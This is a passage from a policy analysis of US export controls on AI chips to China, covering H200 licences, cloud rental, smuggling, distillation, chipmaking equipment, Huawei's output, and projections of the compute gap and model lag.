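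The H200 chip has been the main test of US export policy since January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, shipments to China may not exceed half of the chip's American sales, and exporters must identify users, including remote ones. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips and that these would increase China's total processing power by over 250% relative to the level projected for 2026.

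That percentage depends on the baseline. CSIS expected China to have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million from Huawei. Depending on the mix of models, these chips could do 1.4 to 2.8 times as much arithmetic as 890,000 H200s, so the H200s would add roughly 35% to 70%. The IAPS figure makes more sense as a comparison with one year's new supply. It implies a baseline equivalent to at most 360,000 H200s, which is close to some estimates of Huawei's output in 2026.

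An increase of 35% to 70% is smaller than the 2.3-fold efficiency advantage estimated earlier, but the two multiply. The same is true in inference. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could theoretically let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. If DeepSeek halved the chip time per answer, it would need only 50,000 H200s to serve the same number of users.

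IAPS also calculates that 280,000 H200s would let DeepSeek match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March 2026. But the licences reported earlier limited each approved company to 75,000, so DeepSeek would have needed other companies' chips too.

Beijing has undermined the best argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China, which is that companies able to buy them have less reason to do the kind of work DeepSeek did to support Huawei's. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to purchases of domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio. If that means 70 domestic chips for every 30 foreign ones, a domestic output of 450,000 chips would allow only about 190,000 imports. The institute expects China to use H200s temporarily while its own production grows.

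Apart from the compute China would gain, the main argument against selling it chips is that nobody can check how buyers use them. IAPS points to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia could still legally sell H200 chips to China with a licence in early December 2026, but had stopped doing so. The defence bill would ban exports of the newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, Faisal reports.

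### Renting chips under supervision

Under a supervised cloud policy, Chinese companies would rent chips from American providers, which already meter usage for billing and can cut off a customer. The US government would keep some leverage because the chips would stay outside China. However, customers would keep any models they had already trained, even if they later lost access.

A customer with a fixed allowance of chip-hours can also train more capable models as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after two years the customer can train a model that would have required eight times the allowance at the start.

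Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology discussed a tiered system of checks, strict for Blackwell-class chips and looser for older hardware. They thought it "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because the exporter can attach conditions to each shipment. Chips in the United States raise harder legal questions because they are not exported.

The institute notes that strict identity checks also make foreign governments worry about espionage and encourage them to rely on their own chips. A Chinese laboratory may not want an American company to see when it trains models or how many chips it uses.

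The November 2026 rule only requires licences for the chips used in large rentals and does not ban this kind of renting, so Washington could build a supervised system by granting those licences.

### Closing remote access and smuggling

Strict enforcement would remove rented and smuggled chips from the Chinese total. Supporters argue that these routes supply good chips in large numbers, and that new methods would take years to make up for losing them. They also argue, in a position Rhodium Group attributes to Anthropic and others, that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough for the United States to slow its own development, it can safely do so only if China slows down too.

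The Institute for Security and Technology expects tighter cloud rules to increase demand for chips that companies can own, including smuggled ones, or to push customers to cloud providers outside the United States.

Customers can also split a job into pieces that each stay below the limit. The November rule counts linked data centres as one, but separate rentals under different names are harder to spot. Some of the working group's members noted that if a developer can split a job across ten clusters, regulators may have to set the limit ten times lower. That would cut the November rule's limit from 760 H100s to about 76, which would bring in many ordinary businesses and universities. Methods that reduce communication between chips, such as those in Kimi K3, should make splitting easier.

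Tracking the chips would help against smuggling. According to the institute, early location checks are accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is not precise enough to reliably tell whether a chip is in northern Vietnam or southern China, but inspectors could still use the checks to learn which chips have gone missing or turned up in an unexpected country. In early 2026, Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, so it would not find older ones.

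The remote-access rule is in force, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. It covers changes in how chips are used after purchase, so a data centre that later takes on Chinese customers may also need a licence. But the licence requirement still applies to the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill in January 2026. The defence bill would require the department to license remote access, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop the policy.

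### Restricting inference chips and memory

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chips by memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not do. According to PolicyRisk, it would cover any chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, even if it computes slowly. The H20 has almost three times that bandwidth.

In the earlier example of a model with 30 billion 16-bit parameters, the H20 took 15 milliseconds to read them all. A chip just under the proposed limit would need 43 milliseconds, so it could generate text for one user only about a third as fast. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would cut that to 11 milliseconds, but it would also cut the H20's time to less than 4 milliseconds.

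Better methods can restore the old speed without closing the gap, so they defeat the restriction only if it is meant to keep Chinese use below a fixed amount.

Inference restrictions affect ordinary customers more than training restrictions do, because hospitals and shops run models far more often than they train them. Supporters of inference restrictions can reply that the same is true of surveillance agencies. Huawei's chips already run DeepSeek's models for paying customers, so a ban on Nvidia's inference chips would give Huawei the market where it is strongest.

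The December 2024 restriction on high-bandwidth memory, which remains in force, avoids that problem because Huawei needs the memory to make its own chips. Smaller KV caches reduce the memory each user needs, but a chip still needs fast memory to read the model's parameters.

### Limiting distillation

American developers can try to stop Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation, by checking who their customers are and closing suspicious accounts. Stopping distillation would directly reduce the Chinese companies' efficiency, whereas chip controls reduce their compute. In the earlier calculation, each halving of effective compute adds about 3.3 months to the lag. Ending distillation would therefore add about 2 months if it now multiplies effective compute by 1.5, and about 5 months if it multiplies it by 3.

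It has an advantage over every chip control, which is that it creates no market for Huawei. American companies would also lose little revenue.

It is doubtful that developers can block distillation effectively, because it may need very little material. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, collecting as much material as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models would take only about 400,000 exchanges, or 2.5% of the number that Anthropic complained about. A developer might therefore have to block nearly all such traffic to make a difference, at least for narrow skills like mathematics. Distilling a broader range of abilities probably takes more material.

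Congress has paid less attention to distillation than to chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes four pending bills on AI export controls, none about distillation. The November rule also removed a January 2025 export classification for model parameters. However, the forum reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 because of their hacking abilities.

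### Restricting chipmaking equipment

Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to the American Action Forum. If their governments agree to restrict exports of this equipment, they can limit how many advanced chips China makes. This policy assumes that even with efficiency gains, China will need more chips than its existing factories can produce.

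Agreement with other supplier countries matters because a foreign supplier can replace an American one. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The targeted Chinese firms bought more of ASML's machines while American controls were already in force. The Netherlands restricted these sales only several years later.

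Washington has used rewards and pressure to get allies to match its export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that the December 2024 rules exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align theirs, according to Faisal. Lawmakers softened the bill during negotiations so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. McGuire said the bill would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

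The strongest objection is that China will learn to make the equipment too. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, a type only ASML sells, and hoped to reach volume manufacturing by 2027. If Huawei succeeds, the allies will have lost their leverage and a large customer. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

### How many chips Huawei can make

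Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 of the 910 series in 2025. CSIS projected 1.9 million over the same two years, about three times as many. Foreign supplies may partly explain the gap. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is thought to have made over 2 million processors for the 910B that reached Huawei through shell companies despite the controls.

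Feith's 2026 range for Huawei is equivalent to about 155,000 to 400,000 H200s. Lawfare puts the H200 cap at nearly 900,000 chips, roughly twice the expected output of all Chinese factories, which implies an expected output of about 450,000.

Manufacturing is one limit on China's chip supply. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, lacks EUV machines, so it builds up fine patterns from several coarser exposures. Each extra step can introduce defects. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. If SMIC raised that share from 50% to 90%, it would get 80% more working chips from the same number of wafers, without any new machines.

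Memory is another limit. Huawei relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, and the stacks China stockpiled before December 2024 will run out. At that point, better yields at SMIC would not help much unless Chinese companies could also make enough memory. Each Huawei chip is also weaker. The Ascend 910C does about a third as much arithmetic as Nvidia's B200 and has 40% of its memory bandwidth.

Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind for several years and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Their figures are from July 2025, and DeepSeek has since released software for running models on Ascend chips. That weakens their point about poor software more than their points about manufacturing.

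### Why factories may outlast software gains

American laboratories can copy the training methods that Chinese laboratories publish, so these methods give the Chinese laboratories little lasting advantage. A chip factory gives a more lasting advantage, because SMIC's output does not fall when an American company reads about its process.

A chip industry becomes harder to displace as it grows. Its engineers gain experience, customers rewrite their software for its chips, and its factories keep running as long as the chips sell for more than they cost to make, even if building the factories was a poor investment. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese firms facing American restrictions formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. These relationships may continue after Washington lifts a restriction.

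British cotton production recovered once imports did, which suggests caution here. Chinese companies might likewise return to Nvidia if they could, but the Chinese government has been discouraging them from buying its chips so that Huawei has customers.

### Two projections to 2030

Rhodium Group has modelled two policies, using the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under one of them, a transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud providers. Rhodium projects that the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027, then fall to 5 by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or to 3 if it grows quickly.

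Strict enforcement widens the gap from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030, the gap reaches 17 times with slow growth in Chinese production but falls to 5 times with fast growth.

These projections measure physical compute, so they do not show how far behind Chinese models would be. The table converts them into lags using the rates given earlier, at which frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and required compute halves every eight months. It also assumes that a sixfold compute gap corresponds to a seven-month lag, a lag that already reflects China's current efficiency advantage. The last two columns assume that Chinese laboratories become still more efficient relative to American ones.

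| Policy, year and Chinese chip production | Compute gap | Lag with no further gain | Lag with a 1.5-fold gain | Lag with a 2.3-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 | 7.7 months | 5.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Transactional, 2030, slow growth | 5 | 6.1 months | 4.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Transactional, 2030, fast growth | 3 | 3.7 months | 1.8 months | None |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 | 10.3 months | 8.4 months | 6.3 months |
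| Strict, 2030, slow growth | 17 | 11.9 months | 10.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Strict, 2030, fast growth | 5 | 6.1 months | 4.2 months | 2.2 months |

With a 2.3-fold gain, Chinese laboratories would repeat the whole advantage estimated earlier. If strict enforcement coincided with slow production, even that would not bring the lag back to seven months. They would need a 2.8-fold gain that American laboratories failed to copy.

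Efficiency gains would make strict enforcement counterproductive only if enforcement itself caused gains large enough to offset the wider gap it creates. In 2030, strict enforcement would leave a gap 3.4 times as large as the transactional policy would if Chinese production grows slowly, and 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. No study has found that controls caused a 3.4-fold relative gain in efficiency. A 1.7-fold gain over several years is more plausible, but there is no direct evidence for that either.

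Chinese chip production is a more serious threat to the strict policy. The gap in 2030 is fivefold both under strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth and under the transactional policy with slow growth. If strict enforcement causes the fast growth, its benefit will have disappeared by 2030, although the United States will have had a larger lead in 2027. Whether strict enforcement is the better choice in that case depends mostly on how much the earlier lead matters.

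CSIS argues that national compute totals can mislead, because China needs only one laboratory with enough concentrated compute to match the American leaders. If the United States has 12 times China's compute, the largest American laboratory has a fifth of the American total, and Beijing gives a third of China's to a single company, then the American laboratory has only about seven times as much compute as the Chinese one. CSIS expects concentrating compute this way to stop working once a single model needs millions of chips.

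Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two policies. It also thinks both policies would require closing the unregulated routes. Few Chinese companies would accept supervision by an American cloud provider if they could rent the same chips elsewhere without it.

### What controls cost American firms

Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers to Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had placed on its restricted lists. They compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% relative to what would be expected from market movements, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and a total loss of $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, but their investment did not fall significantly.

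The suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed firms. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found similar spillovers from the 2014 controls on exports to Russia. Affected firms exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Such spillovers could now cost more, because the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

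Neither study measures the cost of the AI chip rules. The AI boom has given Nvidia other customers who want its chips, so it may replace lost Chinese sales more easily than a typical supplier. Equipment makers are probably more like the companies Crosignani and colleagues studied. If ASML cannot sell a machine to SMIC, only another chipmaker could use it, and there are few of those.

The two studies also leave out the benefits of the controls. A $130 billion loss could be worth accepting to delay a dangerous capability, but not to set Chinese models back by a few weeks.

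### Keeping thresholds up to date

A fixed performance threshold permits more capability every year as methods improve. It can also fail from the start if it is based on the wrong measure. CSIS concludes that the 2022 rule took too little account of how much a company can do with many weaker chips and relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale.

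How a regulator should change a limit depends on its aim. The table uses the limit in the November 2026 rule. In the middle column, the limit falls so that the permitted chips can always train a model of the same capability. In the last column, it rises with the compute used for frontier models, which keeps Chinese customers the same distance behind in compute.

| Time after the rule | Limit for a fixed capability | Limit for a fixed distance from the frontier |
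|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 million (760 H100s) | 12 million (760 H100s) |
| One year | 4.2 million (270 H100s) | 54 million (3,400 H100s) |
| Two years | 1.5 million (95 H100s) | 243 million (15,400 H100s) |

After two years, the compute limit needed to keep a lead is 160 times the limit needed to delay a fixed capability. A regulator that has not chosen between these goals cannot know whether to raise or lower its threshold. The limit for delaying a capability also becomes impractical within a few years, as it begins to cover equipment that a university department might own.

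Some rules adjust automatically, such as the H200 licence terms, which cap sales to China at half of American sales. The cap therefore shrinks as American customers move on to newer chips, but it does not adjust for changes in the efficiency of Chinese AI.

Limits written into law are slow to change. PolicyRisk reports that the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act sets technical limits that a committee of officials can change by majority vote, but not until 18 months after the government submits a security strategy to Congress. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, one chip at the limit will by then do what took almost five at the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster, though it took a year to close the loophole for the H800 and 18 months to restrict the H20. However, limits set by law are harder for a president to trade away in negotiations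 with Beijing.

A better rule might require the bureau to review its limits every six months against a published measure, such as the compute that the best open-weight models needed to reach a set score on CAISI's non-public tests. The rule would need to limit the total number of chips. It would also need separate limits for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link speed, because Nvidia has designed chips around rules that left one of these out. Frequent changes would make planning harder for companies, and the measure would not cover anything laboratories keep secret. But the bureau would at least learn when a permitted chip had become good enough for something the rule was meant to prevent.
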